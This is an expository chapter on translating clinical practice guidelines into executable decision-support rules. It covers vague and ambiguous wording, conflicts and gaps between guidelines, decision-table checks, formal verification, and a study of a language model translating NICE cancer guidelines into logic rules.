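Three outcomes tie, and each is the position of one panel. The merge therefore avoids the contradiction and rules out the fourth outcome, but somebody still has to decide whether to treat.

The answer also depends on which columns the encoder counts. "Treat this patient" follows from the other two, so an encoder might reasonably leave it out. Panel A's position is then at a total distance of 2 from the three panels, B's and C's are each at 3, and the last outcome is at 4. Panel A's position wins and the patient gets treatment, although no panel has changed its view.

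Belief merging avoids the theorem because it compares whole positions rather than individual propositions, and because it may leave questions open. This makes it an improvement on majority voting. But its simple form counts every fact equally, so a disagreement over a follow-up appointment matters as much as one over an anticoagulant. A team can correct this with weights, though it then faces the ranking problem again because it has to decide which facts or sources deserve more weight.

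### Whether to fix precedence in advance

The main reason to fix the order before looking at any conflicts is that people who have seen a conflict can pick the rule that gives the answer they want, and the table of clashes shows that a respectable rule often supports each side. The temptation is greatest for people with something at stake. Nine of the 40 members of the 2022 C-CHANGE panel had competing interests, and the organisers told them not to vote on recommendations that those interests could affect. A fixed order also lets an auditor reconstruct each decision, and it gives the software a rule to apply when a patient has a combination of diseases that nobody discussed. Developers of language models rank the instructions their systems receive for similar reasons.

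However, all five rules fail in quite ordinary cases, and a team that ranks its sources without looking at the conflicts loses information. A conflict may turn out to be an intended exception, a difference in vocabulary, or a disagreement that can be settled in a way both panels would accept. CAREPATH's clinicians discussed the conflicts before voting. C-CHANGE decided its voting thresholds in advance, but not which guideline would prevail.

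The best approach is probably to fix the procedure first and then settle the known conflicts individually. Before anyone sees a conflict, the team can decide who votes, how large a majority it needs and who has to stand aside. It also needs a default for conflicts that nobody foresaw. For most long-term treatment, it is sensible to show the doctor both recommendations and take no automatic action. But this has the same effect as a rule that prohibitions override permissions, so urgent treatments need their own default.

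The team can then work through the known conflicts and record the reason for each decision. If the same reason keeps settling the same kind of conflict, the team can make it a precedence rule for that kind alone. It should first test the rule on decided cases that it didn't use to write the rule, because five plausible rules have already failed on examples as common as mammograms and heart failure.

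## Translating each rulebook into executable rules

Once a team has chosen its guidelines and agreed how to resolve conflicts between them, it has to encode each one as executable rules. It makes sense to finish encoding every guideline separately before comparing any of them. Software compares only the encoded rules, so it can't distinguish what a guideline panel decided from what an encoder guessed.

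One of the fullest accounts of this work comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In 2003 the VA and the Department of Defense published a guideline on opioids for chronic non-cancer pain. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* (Trafton, Martins and colleagues, 2010) describes how a team turned that guideline into ATHENA-Opioid Therapy, a system that reads a patient's record and advises the doctor during a visit. Informaticians and pain specialists met about 30 times over nine months to draft the rules.

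### One recommendation, step by step

The opioid guideline contains the sentence "long-acting agents are effective for continuous, chronic pain". A pain specialist can use it as it stands. An encoder has to do six things with it:

1. Find the conditions. The sentence names continuous, chronic pain, but the guideline's title adds that the pain must not come from cancer. Conditions can sit anywhere in the document.
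2. Define every term. Somebody has to list the drugs that count as long-acting, say how many months make pain chronic, and decide whether pain that eases at night is still continuous.
3. Map the terms to codes and local data. The VA team listed the diagnosis codes for each named condition and the pharmacy codes for each class of drug. If no field in the record holds a fact, the software has to ask the doctor for it or do without.
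4. Fix the strength. This sentence doesn't tell anyone to do anything. It reports that the drugs work, and the encoder has to decide whether that amounts to a recommendation.
5. Settle order and timing. Elsewhere the guideline calls for a review of the patient's current medicines before the first opioid, so the rule has to wait for that review.
6. Record the source, including the passage, every definition the encoder supplied and the person who approved it.

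The result might look like this:

```
IF        [pain diagnosis codes] on record for at least [N] months
AND       pain does not come from cancer     (ask the clinician)
AND       pain is continuous                 (ask the clinician)
THEN      show [list of long-acting opioids] as an option
STRENGTH  none stated; encoder chose "option"
TIMING    after a review of current medicines
SOURCE    2003 guideline, [page]; [N] set by [name, date]
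```

The encoder supplies most of the detail in the executable rules. So that doctors could check these additions without reading code, the VA team wrote its rules both in software and in a "Rules Document" in plain but very specific English.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

Unclear wording can be ambiguous or vague, and the two need different repairs. An ambiguous phrase has two or more distinct meanings, and the panel usually intended one of them, so an encoder who asks the panel will normally get an answer. A vague phrase has a single meaning but no exact boundary. For example, everyone agrees that a patient on dialysis has severe kidney failure, but not on where "severe" begins. An encoder who asks about a vague phrase may find that the panel never decided on a boundary.

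Suppose a guideline says to offer a drug to "patients with diabetes and hypertension or kidney disease". It could mean either of these:

```
diabetes AND (hypertension OR kidney disease)
(diabetes AND hypertension) OR kidney disease
```

A patient with kidney disease alone gets the drug only under the second reading. Lawyers call this syntactic ambiguity. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, Garner distinguishes it from lexical ambiguity, where a word's meaning is unclear, and from contextual ambiguity, where a clause is clear by itself but its place in the document isn't. Contextual ambiguity is common in guidelines because a general recommendation and its exception may be forty pages apart.

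Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2013) encoded the Dutch general practitioners' guideline of the time in *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation*. Their rule first checks for any reason to avoid an anticoagulant and, if it finds one, recommends an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin. Otherwise it calculates the patient's CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. It recommends an anticoagulant for patients with two or more points and an antiplatelet drug for the rest.

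The guideline referred to severe renal failure and liver failure but gave no cut-off for either, so the software team had to choose its own. Because the software checks for contraindications before the score, those cut-offs can determine the treatment whatever the patient's score. An 80-year-old who has already had a stroke scores at least three points, but if her kidney function is just below the cut-off, she gets a drug that lowers the risk of stroke by about 20% instead of one that lowers it by about 60%. If the cut-off is too lenient, she may get the more effective drug and bleed.

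Drug labels have the same weakness. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, a study of official prescribing information, rates each contraindication for clarity to the prescriber and, separately, for whether a machine could code it. "Impaired renal function" without a cut-off counts as unclear. "Liver disease" is easy to code but also counts as unclear, because it covers many diagnoses that pose no particular risk with the drug. Coding such a phrase can make it look more precise than it is.

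Some vagueness comes from careless drafting. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* quotes complaints about "weasel words" such as "if clinically appropriate", and cites a finding that Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. The wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the clear recommendations may also have been easier to carry out. Better drafting can't remove all vagueness, because many medical phenomena themselves have borderline cases, as Hofmann (2021) points out in *Vagueness in Medicine*.

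Panels also write vaguely on purpose. Trafton's team came to suspect this of several passages in the opioid guideline, and could reproduce the vagueness in an algorithm only by wording the advice carefully. For example, the experts couldn't agree on when a trial of an opioid has failed, so ATHENA always shows stopping the drug as an option and explains in detail how to do it, but lets the doctor decide when.

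Gupta and Kastner (2021), in *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, ask panels to say when they are being deliberately vague and explain why. In advice that "infrequent" blood-glucose testing is appropriate for some people with type 2 diabetes, they replace "infrequent" with once or twice a week and add a note that the panel settled the frequency by consensus because the evidence was insufficient. An encoder needs the number to make the rule executable, and needs the note to see that a conflict with another panel's number may not mean much.

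Another option is fuzzy logic, which lets a fact have any truth value from 0 to 1 instead of only true or false. Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of the Arden Syntax*, report that the standard added it in version 2.9, partly because guidelines contain so many terms of this sort. An encoder could define kidney failure as fully severe at a filtration rate of 15 or below, not severe at 30 or above, and partly severe in between. A patient at 20 would then get (30 − 20) / 15, or about 0.67. This describes borderline patients better than a single cutoff does, but the doctor still either prescribes the anticoagulant or doesn't, so someone has to decide what truth value is enough to withhold it.

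### What "should" obliges a doctor to do

Guideline panels intend the verb in a recommendation to show how binding it is. Researchers showed 12 such verbs and phrases to people who had registered for a US health research conference in 2008, and 445 of them rated how much obligation they thought a guideline's authors intended by each, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Must" had a median of 100, with little variation. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. The other phrases fell in between, and their ratings varied widely and overlapped, even though more than half of the respondents had experience developing guidelines.

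An encoder can therefore separate "must" from "may" with some confidence, but can't safely rank the phrases in between against each other, and most recommendations use those phrases. Similarly, a survey of 136 German-speaking guideline developers found close agreement about how binding "must" and "must not" are, but not about "shall" or "should". The developers also judged two of five negative phrasings to be more binding than their positive versions, so "should not" may be a stronger instruction than "should". If so, a system that already gives prohibitions priority would count that difference twice.

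Some guideline panels define their verbs. *Strength of Recommendations*, a page from an ADHD guideline, reserves "must" for legal duties and occasional cases where ignoring the advice could be extremely serious or life-threatening. It uses "offer" for strong recommendations, so a person or machine that skips this page will mistake strong advice for a suggestion. Definitions have limits, though. *Evidence-informed language* (2025), a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, notes that guideline writers don't seem to agree on how often readers should act on a given wording, and concludes that wording alone won't solve the problem.

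The safest practice is to encode the published grade where there is one and keep the original verb next to it. For the quarter of US society recommendations that have no grade, the encoder can ask the panel how strong the recommendation is. If the panel doesn't answer, recording the strength as unknown is better than inferring it from "should", because a precedence rule based on strength would apply the inferred value as if the panel had assigned it.

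### The curly braces problem

A well-defined rule still needs data, and every hospital stores its data differently. The designers of Arden Syntax met this problem in 1989. They wanted hospitals to exchange Arden's decision modules with few changes, but no standard model of patient data was in wide use. So they let each hospital write its own database query and put it between curly braces. In simplified form, a module might contain:

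```
data:    gfr := read last {this hospital's query for filtration rate};
logic:   if gfr < 30 then conclude true; endif;
action:  write "Kidney function is low. Check the dose.";
```

Another hospital can reuse a module's logic and message, but its staff have to rewrite the text between the braces for every item of data in every module. Informaticians call this the curly braces problem, and Jenders and colleagues stress that it affects any language for sharing medical rules, not just Arden. *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2011), a paper on an XML version of Arden, lists the problem among the explanations for the language's limited use after nearly two decades, although several large vendors built it into their products.

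Rewriting the query involves medical decisions as well as technical ones. "Last filtration rate" could mean the last result from this hospital or from any laboratory, and that result could be two days or two years old. Two hospitals running the same module can therefore give the same patient different advice.

The data may also be missing or wrong. Arts and colleagues found no code for "fundus bleeds of the eye", a finding in the Dutch guideline, so they had to adapt the rule to work without it. Records of earlier strokes were often incomplete or inaccurate, so the software asks the doctor which type of stroke the patient had and stores the answer. The VA's record system didn't distinguish allergies from other adverse reactions, so ATHENA treats every entry as an allergy. This is cautious, but it will rule out some drugs that only upset the patient's stomach.

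Standard formats and vocabularies now make the mapping easier. Medexter's *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C.* describes a proposal to use FHIR as Arden's common data model, so that far less of each module would need rewriting. In *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine*, von Dincklage, Bublitz and colleagues (2025) found existing international codes for 52 of the 58 medical concepts they needed. They had to define the other six themselves, mostly scores and staff roles specific to intensive care. However, FHIR can't supply missing data, such as a stroke diagnosis that nobody entered.

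### Who does the encoding

In *Representing Clinical Guidelines in GLIF*, Patel and colleagues (1998) studied how physicians and computer scientists at three sites encoded a guideline on encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function, in the Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF). The participants worked alone and together. Their encodings differed in content and structure. Physicians used their knowledge of the disease to add information that the guideline didn't state. Computer scientists stayed close to the text and mostly added only what GLIF's logic required.

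A physician encoding a guideline may fill a gap correctly or with the custom of one hospital, and readers of the finished rule can't tell which parts came from the guideline panel. A literal encoding is easier to trace but keeps every omission in the guideline. When physicians and computer scientists worked together, they produced consistent encodings that combined medical knowledge with a sound structure, and Patel's team recommended mixed teams over either profession alone. The study examined how people think while encoding, so it doesn't show how often differences between encodings would have changed a patient's treatment.

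A stricter language helps somewhat. In *Analysis of the process of encoding guidelines*, Patel, Branch and colleagues (2002) filmed two medical informaticians as they encoded two guidelines in GLIF2 and in its more formal successor, GLIF3. The GLIF3 versions were more detailed and less ambiguous. The study was very small, but its result is believable because encoders can't skip a question when the language requires a value for every field.

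Marking up the guideline's text before writing rules may also help. *Does GEM-encoding clinical practice guidelines improve the quality of knowledge bases?* (Georg, Séroussi and Bouaud, 2003) compares two sets of rules from the same Canadian hypertension guideline. Two physicians wrote one set by hand, and the researchers derived the other automatically after labelling the text with the Guideline Elements Model (GEM), a scheme for tagging the parts of a recommendation. The derived rules were more specific and covered more clinical situations. But the researchers first had to interpret the guideline's treatment sequences, and they cite earlier work in which different people produced substantially different GEM versions of the same text.

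### Checking the rules with the guideline's authors

Trafton's team sent its Rules Document to three people who wrote the opioid guideline and asked whether each rule matched what they had intended, a check that most encoders can't make. The team asked again after a redesign.

| Type of rule | Agreement, first round | Agreement, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Who the system covers | 66% | 100% |
| Starting doses | 93% | 43% |
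| Doses when stopping | 28% | 100% |
| Medical contraindications | 80% | 69% |
| Psychosocial contraindications | 63% | 100% |

The first round showed that the encoders had applied the guideline's limit to non-cancer pain too literally, excluding every patient with a cancer diagnosis. The authors objected that people with cancer also get arthritis and bad backs. In the final version, the system advises on these patients and warns that the advice may not apply if the cancer is causing the pain. The authors also persuaded the team to drop a rule against providing opioids to patients who lived more than 200 miles from a VA clinic.

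More broadly, they complained that the system gave a single best guess, such as raising the dose by a certain amount, when the right choice depended on the patient's goals and on facts that weren't in any record. The team rebuilt it to show every option, with arguments for and against each.

The fall in agreement on starting doses is less alarming than it looks, because one concern applied to many of the starting rules and a change of wording fixed them all. In the second round, one author noticed that many short-acting opioids come combined with acetaminophen or an anti-inflammatory drug, and that patients may be taking more of that added drug from a pharmacy. The guideline had only included an instruction to review current medicines. As the major errors disappeared, the authors read more closely and found smaller ones, so a single agreement rate is a poor measure of how finished an encoding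 is.

The German intensive-care project that von Dincklage and colleagues describe added a further check. The team split ten quality indicators, which measure whether a hospital provides good care, into 31 separately measurable parts. They wrote each part in a restricted language that both clinicians and programmers could read, limited to medical concepts, numbers and connectors such as AND, OR and NOT. After the programmers wrote the final code, a data specialist who had never seen the original indicators translated it back into that language. Nine clinicians, including those who wrote the indicators, then compared this translation with the intended meaning.

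Blinding matters because someone who knows the original will unconsciously supply whatever the code leaves out. But blinding doesn't help with vagueness that the clinicians share. For example, the published overview still refers to a "low number" of ventilator-associated pneumonias and to a limit of 6 to 7 mL/kg on the volume of each breath. The project also didn't run the indicators on patient data.

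### Translation by a language model

Few guideline teams can spare specialists for 30 meetings, so researchers have long tried to automate the work. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) found 47 studies that tested automation from 2001 to 2025, 26 of them on encoding. Older programs searched for fixed patterns of words. One found 72% to 80% of the relevant items in a breast cancer guideline, but only 20% to 35% of what it returned was correct. Language models do much better on structured fields and less well where the text needs interpretation.

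Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had Claude Opus 4.5 translate the diagnosis and staging advice in NICE's guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer. The target was answer set programming, a language of logical rules from which a solver derives whatever follows for a given patient. One such rule reads:

```
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice").
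```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then defined the relations between them, such as "have" and "offer", and finally wrote the rules using only those terms and relations. For each step it received six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guideline. A person could inspect and correct the output of each step before the next one began.

The three-step method produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared every rule with the original recommendation and judged most of them correct. Without any examples, the model couldn't produce valid code. With examples but no intermediate steps, it did somewhat worse than the three-step method on pancreatic cancer and slightly better on lung cancer, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. The three-step method left fewer lung cancer recommendations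 untranslated. Gupta and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a faulty rule is easier to correct than a missing one. That is true if someone compares each rule with the original text. Otherwise, a missing rule is probably safer than a plausible but incomplete one.

Omissions were the most common error. The model dropped qualifiers such as "urgent", and wrote that a patient needed "surveillance" without saying for what. It also had trouble with the order of steps. NICE recommends a pancreatic protocol CT scan before doctors drain a blocked bile duct, but the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure. The resulting rule can recommend the scan but doesn't delay the drainage until the scan is done. The model rarely invented details. The reviewers found one case in the pancreatic rules, where it wrote "pancreatic protocol CT" for a plain "CT", probably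 because the longer phrase appeared so often nearby. Some sentences could not be translated into rules, such as one telling regional cancer alliances to arrange rapid access to scanners, which isn't about any patient.

The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient descriptions from oncologists. Average precision was 0.894, meaning about 89% of the system's recommendations also appeared in the clinicians' reference answers. Average recall was 0.766, so the system missed nearly a quarter of what the clinicians would have recommended. Most of these errors came from how the model turned the descriptions into facts, not from the rules. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the pancreatic rules, and the researchers did not test the lung cancer rules this way.

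One weakness of the logic in this kind of program is that it treats anything the record doesn't state as false. Given a rule to offer a drug unless the patient has kidney failure, the program will offer it to a patient whose kidney function nobody has tested. A safe encoding has to distinguish "no" from "unknown" for every fact that could block a treatment.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest model of its kind at the time of the study. Much stronger models have come out since, and they will probably lose fewer words like "urgent" and "before". But no model can recover a cut-off that the panel never set. A more capable model may even supply a sensible number, as the physicians in the GLIF study did, and do it so smoothly that reviewers don't notice.

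### Conflicts that translation creates or hides

When two encoded guidelines contradict each other, the team needs to know whether the panels disagreed or the encoding created the conflict. Suppose one guideline recommends an anticoagulant except in "severe kidney failure", and another prohibits the same drug when the filtration rate is below 30. The rules conflict for every patient with a rate between 15 and 30 if the first guideline's encoder defines "severe" as below 15, but not if the encoder defines it as below 30.

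To test whether a conflict comes from the sources, the encoder can treat each vague term as a range of defensible values. A conflict that persists across the whole range was in the sources. If it appears only for some values, it depends on the encoder's choice, and the team should ask the panel about the definition before using any precedence rule. The mammogram conflict was in the sources, because "every year" and "every two years" contain no vague term to adjust. Checking for a missing exception instead requires rereading both documents for a condition that the encoder left out.

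Translation can also hide real conflicts, which is worse because nobody will look for them. If one guideline calls for an urgent referral and another for a routine one, and the encoder drops the adjectives, both rules become "refer". The VA team's first draft would have turned off the opioid rules for a patient with both cancer and arthritis, so any contradiction between those rules and a cancer guideline would have been missing from the merged specification.

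The obvious way to find such problems is to have two people encode the same guideline independently, since every difference between their versions marks a place where the text is open to interpretation or someone made a mistake. This used to double an already large amount of work. A language model can now produce ten versions in an afternoon, but ten runs of one model may all make the same mistake, as the repeated failure over the bile duct shows. Agreement between a model and a clinician who worked separately would be better evidence that the encoding is correct.

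### Writing the text and the code together

Most of these difficulties arise because someone encodes a guideline after the panel has finished writing it. The panel could instead produce the rules along with the text. Chehab, Lathrop and colleagues, in *Development of computable guidelines* (2025), extend the GIN-McMaster checklist, a widely used list of steps for developing guidelines, to cover this. They want guideline developers, informaticians and the people who will put the advice into practice to work together from the start.

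The World Health Organization's SMART Guidelines programme publishes "digital adaptation kits" for a growing number of topics. Each kit restates a guideline as data items, decision tables and workflows that any country can adapt to its own software. Altammami's review includes a 2021 project that encoded such material on family planning and sexually transmitted infections in FHIR. Germany's intensive-care society adopted the coded indicators as its official digital version, so hospitals no longer have to interpret the prose themselves.

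Encoding a guideline during drafting can also improve its text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could run its drafts through an automatic translator and review any recommendation that translates badly, since its wording may well be unclear to doctors too. If "severe renal failure" comes back as a blank, the panel can define it while the relevant experts are still available.

Some panels can agree on a sentence only because it is vague. If they have to name a number, they may split or choose one that no one has much confidence in. The panel can avoid this by writing the uncertainty into the rule, for example by having the software ask the doctor to judge whether an opioid trial has failed. Defining terms precisely also doesn't make different panels agree. Two panels may choose different numbers for severe kidney failure, but the conflict between them is then real and anyone can see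 it.

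## Checking each rulebook for gaps and contradictions

A guideline can contradict itself. In 1994 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a protocol for treating jaundice in healthy newborns. Jaundice is a yellowing of the skin caused by too much bilirubin in the blood. Under the protocol, babies who are jaundiced in their first 24 hours don't count as healthy, so it shouldn't apply to them. But under another passage, doctors should measure bilirubin in these babies. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) reports six inconsistencies in the protocol, including this one.

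Suppose a team merged this protocol, unchecked, with a second guideline that sends such babies to a specialist without a test. The software would report a conflict, and the team might settle it with a precedence rule, even though the Academy's own definition excludes these babies from its protocol and the two panels may not disagree. Gaps are also misleading when only one of two guidelines covers a group of patients, because the merged specification will follow that guideline and the other panel will appear to have no objection. The team should therefore check each guideline by itself before comparing them.

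### Decision tables

Shiffman and Greenes (1994), in *Improving Clinical Guidelines with Logic and Decision-table Techniques*, describe a way to check a guideline for gaps and contradictions. The encoder lists every fact the guideline relies on, with its possible values, and writes out every combination. After striking out the impossible combinations, the encoder fills in any actions the guideline's rules prescribe for each of the others. A combination with no action is a gap, and one with two incompatible actions is a contradiction. Shiffman and Greenes applied this method to a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) guideline on immunising newborns against hepatitis B, a liver infection that a mother can pass to her baby at birth, and found that the guideline was incomplete.

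A toy version shows how this works. The four rules below are invented for illustration and are not medical advice:

```
A  IF mother infected AND baby at most 12 hours old
   THEN vaccinate now and give antibodies
B  IF mother not infected AND baby weighs at least 2,000 g
   THEN vaccinate now
C  IF baby weighs under 2,000 g
   THEN delay the vaccine
D  IF mother's status unknown AND baby at most 12 hours old
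   THEN vaccinate now
```

The mother's status has three values, and birth weight and hours since birth have two each, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 rows.

| Mother infected? | Birth weight | Hours since birth | Rules that apply | Result (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,000 g or more | 12 or less | A | Vaccine and antibodies |
| Yes | 2,000 g or more | Over 12 | None | **Gap** |
| Yes | Under 2,000 g | 12 or less | A, C | **Contradiction** |
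| Yes | Under 2,000 g | Over 12 | C | Delay |
| No | 2,000 g or more | 12 or less | B | Vaccine |
| No | 2,000 g or more | Over 12 | B | Vaccine |
| No | Under 2,000 g | 12 or less | C | Delay |
| No | Under 2,000 g | Over 12 | C | Delay |
| Unknown | 2,000 g or more | 12 or less | D | Vaccine |
| Unknown | 2,000 g or more | Over 12 | None | **Gap** |
| Unknown | Under 2,000 g | 12 or less | C, D | **Contradiction** |
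| Unknown | Under 2,000 g | Over 12 | C | Delay |

The table has two gaps and two contradictions. It also has a worse problem that the check can't detect. A small baby more than 12 hours old whose mother is infected gets exactly one instruction, so that row passes, but the instruction is to delay the vaccine for a baby at high risk.

Whoever wrote rule C was probably thinking only of babies whose mothers aren't infected. If the encoder adds that condition, both contradictions disappear and two more rows become empty. All four gaps then concern babies over 12 hours old whose mothers are infected or have unknown status, so the encoder can ask the panel a single question about what to do for babies who miss the 12-hour window.

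Every row in this table is possible because of how the encoder stores the facts. If the mother's status were stored as two yes-or-no facts, "latest test positive" and "latest test negative", the table would have 16 rows, and the encoder would have to remove the four in which both are true.

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that did a similar check more than a decade before Shiffman and Greenes. It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at a Stanford clinic on cancer patients in treatment trials. The program once proposed a missing rule for a meaningless combination of facts, and while discussing it the team realized that several yes-or-no facts made more sense as values of a single variable. The program also found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

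The program treated every combination without a rule as a gap, even an impossible one such as a pregnant man. It also had to distinguish default rules, meant to apply only when no other rule did, or it would have reported every exception to them as a contradiction. Suwa and colleagues therefore wanted a checker to list possible errors and leave an expert to decide which were real.

### How the table grows

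The number of rows is the product of the number of values each fact can take, so each new yes-or-no fact doubles it. Ten more such facts would turn the 12 rows into 12,288. A numerical fact multiplies the rows only by the number of ranges that the rules distinguish. For example, ONCOCIN's rules on one drug mentioned only the first cycle of chemotherapy, so the program divided cycles into "1" and "other".

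An encoder can also merge rows whose differences don't affect the action. Toussi, Lamy and colleagues (2009), in *Using data mining techniques to explore physicians' therapeutic decisions*, did this with the French national guideline on type 2 diabetes. They combined six facts: acute symptoms, HbA1c (a measure of average blood glucose), current treatment, body mass index, kidney failure and old age. This gave 192 combinations, which they reduced to 16 patient profiles.

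This growth is another reason to check guidelines separately. Two guidelines with 192 combinations each take 384 rows in separate tables. If they share no facts, a joint table has 36,864 rows, and each gap in one guideline appears in 192 of them.

A table can only reveal gaps among the values someone has listed. The French panel saw no benefit in combining three oral diabetes drugs, and the guideline's list of current treatments didn't include that combination. A table built only from the guideline's terms would have had no row for patients already taking three drugs, but the researchers found at least 34 such patients among the 463 in a hospital database. Encoders should compare their list of values with real records before relying on the table.

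### How much guidelines leave out

Toussi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap. A rule is missing if the guideline doesn't cover the patient's situation, as with the patients on three drugs. It is incomplete if the guideline covers the situation but doesn't fully specify the action. For example, the panel recommended two oral drugs for patients whose HbA1c stayed above 8% on the maximum dose of one, but didn't say which two.

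The guideline didn't name even a type of treatment for five of the 16 profiles, and 300 of the 463 patients fell into those five. These were hospital patients, many already on insulin, so the share would probably be smaller in general practice.

Altammami and colleagues' review includes a larger check, in which Bouaud and colleagues (2009) examined the rules of ASTI, a primary care decision support system that drew on French hypertension guidelines. They sorted the system's advice by source, first for 44,571 theoretical patient profiles and then for 435 real patients.

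| Source of the advice | Share of theoretical profiles | Share of real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, with graded research evidence | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Guidelines, by professional agreement | 12.6% | 46.9% |
| A specialist, with no guideline recommendation | 86.9% | 44.8% |

Altammami and colleagues report explicit coverage of 12.6%, which appears to leave out the small group with graded evidence. Either way, the guidelines had no recommendation for nearly nine in ten profiles. They covered a much larger share of real patients because some combinations are more common than others, and panels write for the common ones. The share of profiles therefore exaggerates the problem, but 45% of patients is still too many to treat as exceptions.

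A team can use the same comparison to work first on the gaps that contain the most patients. But it can't rely on patient counts alone. The sample had only 435 patients for more than 38,000 uncovered profiles, so almost all the gaps contained no patients, and some of those may be dangerous.

### What to do in a gap

When a guideline doesn't cover a patient's case, a system can stay silent, generalise from cases the guideline does cover, or refer the patient to someone else. Staying silent adds no work for the doctor and avoids inventing advice, but the doctor can't tell whether the guideline has no recommendation, the record lacks a test result, or the software found nothing wrong.

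Generalising is useful when the fact that puts the patient outside the guideline doesn't affect the treatment, but software can't determine from the table whether it does. In the toy example, one gap is the larger baby of an infected mother, now more than 12 hours old. Changing one fact at a time leads to four neighbouring rows. One calls for the vaccine and antibodies, one for the vaccine alone and one for delay, and the fourth is also a gap.

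Toussi and colleagues tried to generalise from doctors' behaviour instead. They ran a program that learns decision trees on the prescriptions for patients in each gap, and it produced 27 rules. Some were plausible. For example, when patients had an HbA1c above 8% on three oral drugs, doctors switched them to insulin if their morning blood glucose was over 230 mg/dl and otherwise continued the three drugs. The panel accepted three-drug treatment, which these doctors were already prescribing, when it revised the guideline in 2006.

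Other rules were much less convincing. For patients on three drugs with a slightly lower HbA1c, the program made the choice of insulin depend on cholesterol, and the insulin branch was based on two patients. Even a rule based on many patients describes what one hospital's doctors usually do, which was also the weakness of Watson for Oncology. Toussi and colleagues sensibly suggest that panels use such rules for discussion where there is no good evidence.

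Referral is the most cautious choice for an individual patient, but it wouldn't work as a general policy. A family doctor who referred everyone outside the hypertension guidelines would have sent about 195 of Bouaud's 435 patients to specialists, though most of them probably needed only an ordinary prescription.

The right response depends on the gap. If a rule is incomplete, the system can show what the panel decided and leave the rest to the doctor. For example, it can recommend adding a second oral drug and note that the guideline doesn't specify which one. If a rule is missing, the system can report this and identify the fact that puts the patient outside the guideline. For common gaps, specialists can write advice beforehand, as ASTI's specialist did, provided that the doctor can see it isn't from the guideline. *Representation of clinical practice guidelines* (1997) describes decision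 tables with extra layers beneath the rules for recording sources and the quality of the evidence. These layers would be a good place to record that the advice came from a specialist. The system can then reserve referral for gaps where a wrong guess could do serious harm and a specialist is likely to know more.

The encoder should record "no recommendation" explicitly, whatever the system does in such cases. Otherwise, software that later compares two guidelines may treat an empty row as permission to follow the other guideline.

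### Checking treatment over time

A decision table describes one decision at a time, but many guidelines prescribe treatment that lasts days or years. Each step may be sensible but the whole sequence impossible to carry out. Duftschmid and Miksch (2001), in *Knowledge-based verification of clinical guidelines by detection of anomalies*, worked on this problem with guidelines for newborns. Adapting a guideline to a hospital can introduce new errors, so a check that a computer can repeat is more useful than a single careful reading. Altammami and colleagues credit this line of work with finding contradictory recommendations and dead ends (points with no next step) that human reviewers often missed.

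Duftschmid's *Verification of temporal scheduling constraints in clinical practice guidelines* (2002) applied the approach to timing. The method calculates the interval that all the timing rules together allow between any two activities. Suppose a guideline calls for a blood test 12 to 24 hours after the first dose of a drug and a second dose 24 to 36 hours after the test. The doses must then be 36 to 60 hours apart. If another page says to give the second dose within 30 hours of the first, nobody can follow the guideline, although no two of its three instructions contradict each other.

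### Protocure: proving properties of a protocol

The EU-funded Protocure project went furthest, as ten Teije and colleagues wanted to prove mathematically that a guideline has the properties its users expect. They chose the jaundice protocol and a Dutch general practitioners' guideline on type 2 diabetes, both of good quality by the standards of the time, and first modelled each in the plan language Asbru. The ten pages of the jaundice protocol became about 40 plans, which filled 18 pages even in a simplified notation.

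This modelling alone exposed 61 anomalies, the researchers' term for anything that prevents a satisfactory reading of the text.

| Protocol | Ambiguity | Incompleteness | Inconsistency | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the inconsistencies were between text, tables and flowcharts meant to give the same recommendation. "Incompleteness" here includes undefined terms, such as a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, as well as gaps in a decision table.

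Three medical experts judged a selection of the results. They didn't consider most of the jaundice problems clinically serious, although one expert, who also develops guidelines, thought some of them showed a serious lack of care. They rated about half of the diabetes problems very serious and one extremely serious. The paper's abstract says only that the experts found the problems serious, which makes the method look better than the interviews do.

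The team then translated the jaundice model into the logic of KIV, a theorem prover that is partly automatic and partly guided by a person. One property they checked came from the plan for intensive phototherapy, which uses light to break down bilirubin. Under the plan, bilirubin should fall by at least 1 mg/dl within four to six hours. KIV proved this automatically in more than a thousand steps. But the proof was easy, and doesn't show that phototherapy works, because the plan tells staff to abort the treatment if bilirubin doesn't fall enough, so any treatment still running must have met the target.

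An organisation concerned with the quality of jaundice care had recommended no more than one bilirubin test after phototherapy ends. The team also tried to prove that the protocol complied with this recommendation, and found that it didn't. If doctors stopped phototherapy and observed the baby for more than 24 hours, a part of the protocol that calls for a new measurement every 12 to 24 hours could lead to two tests.

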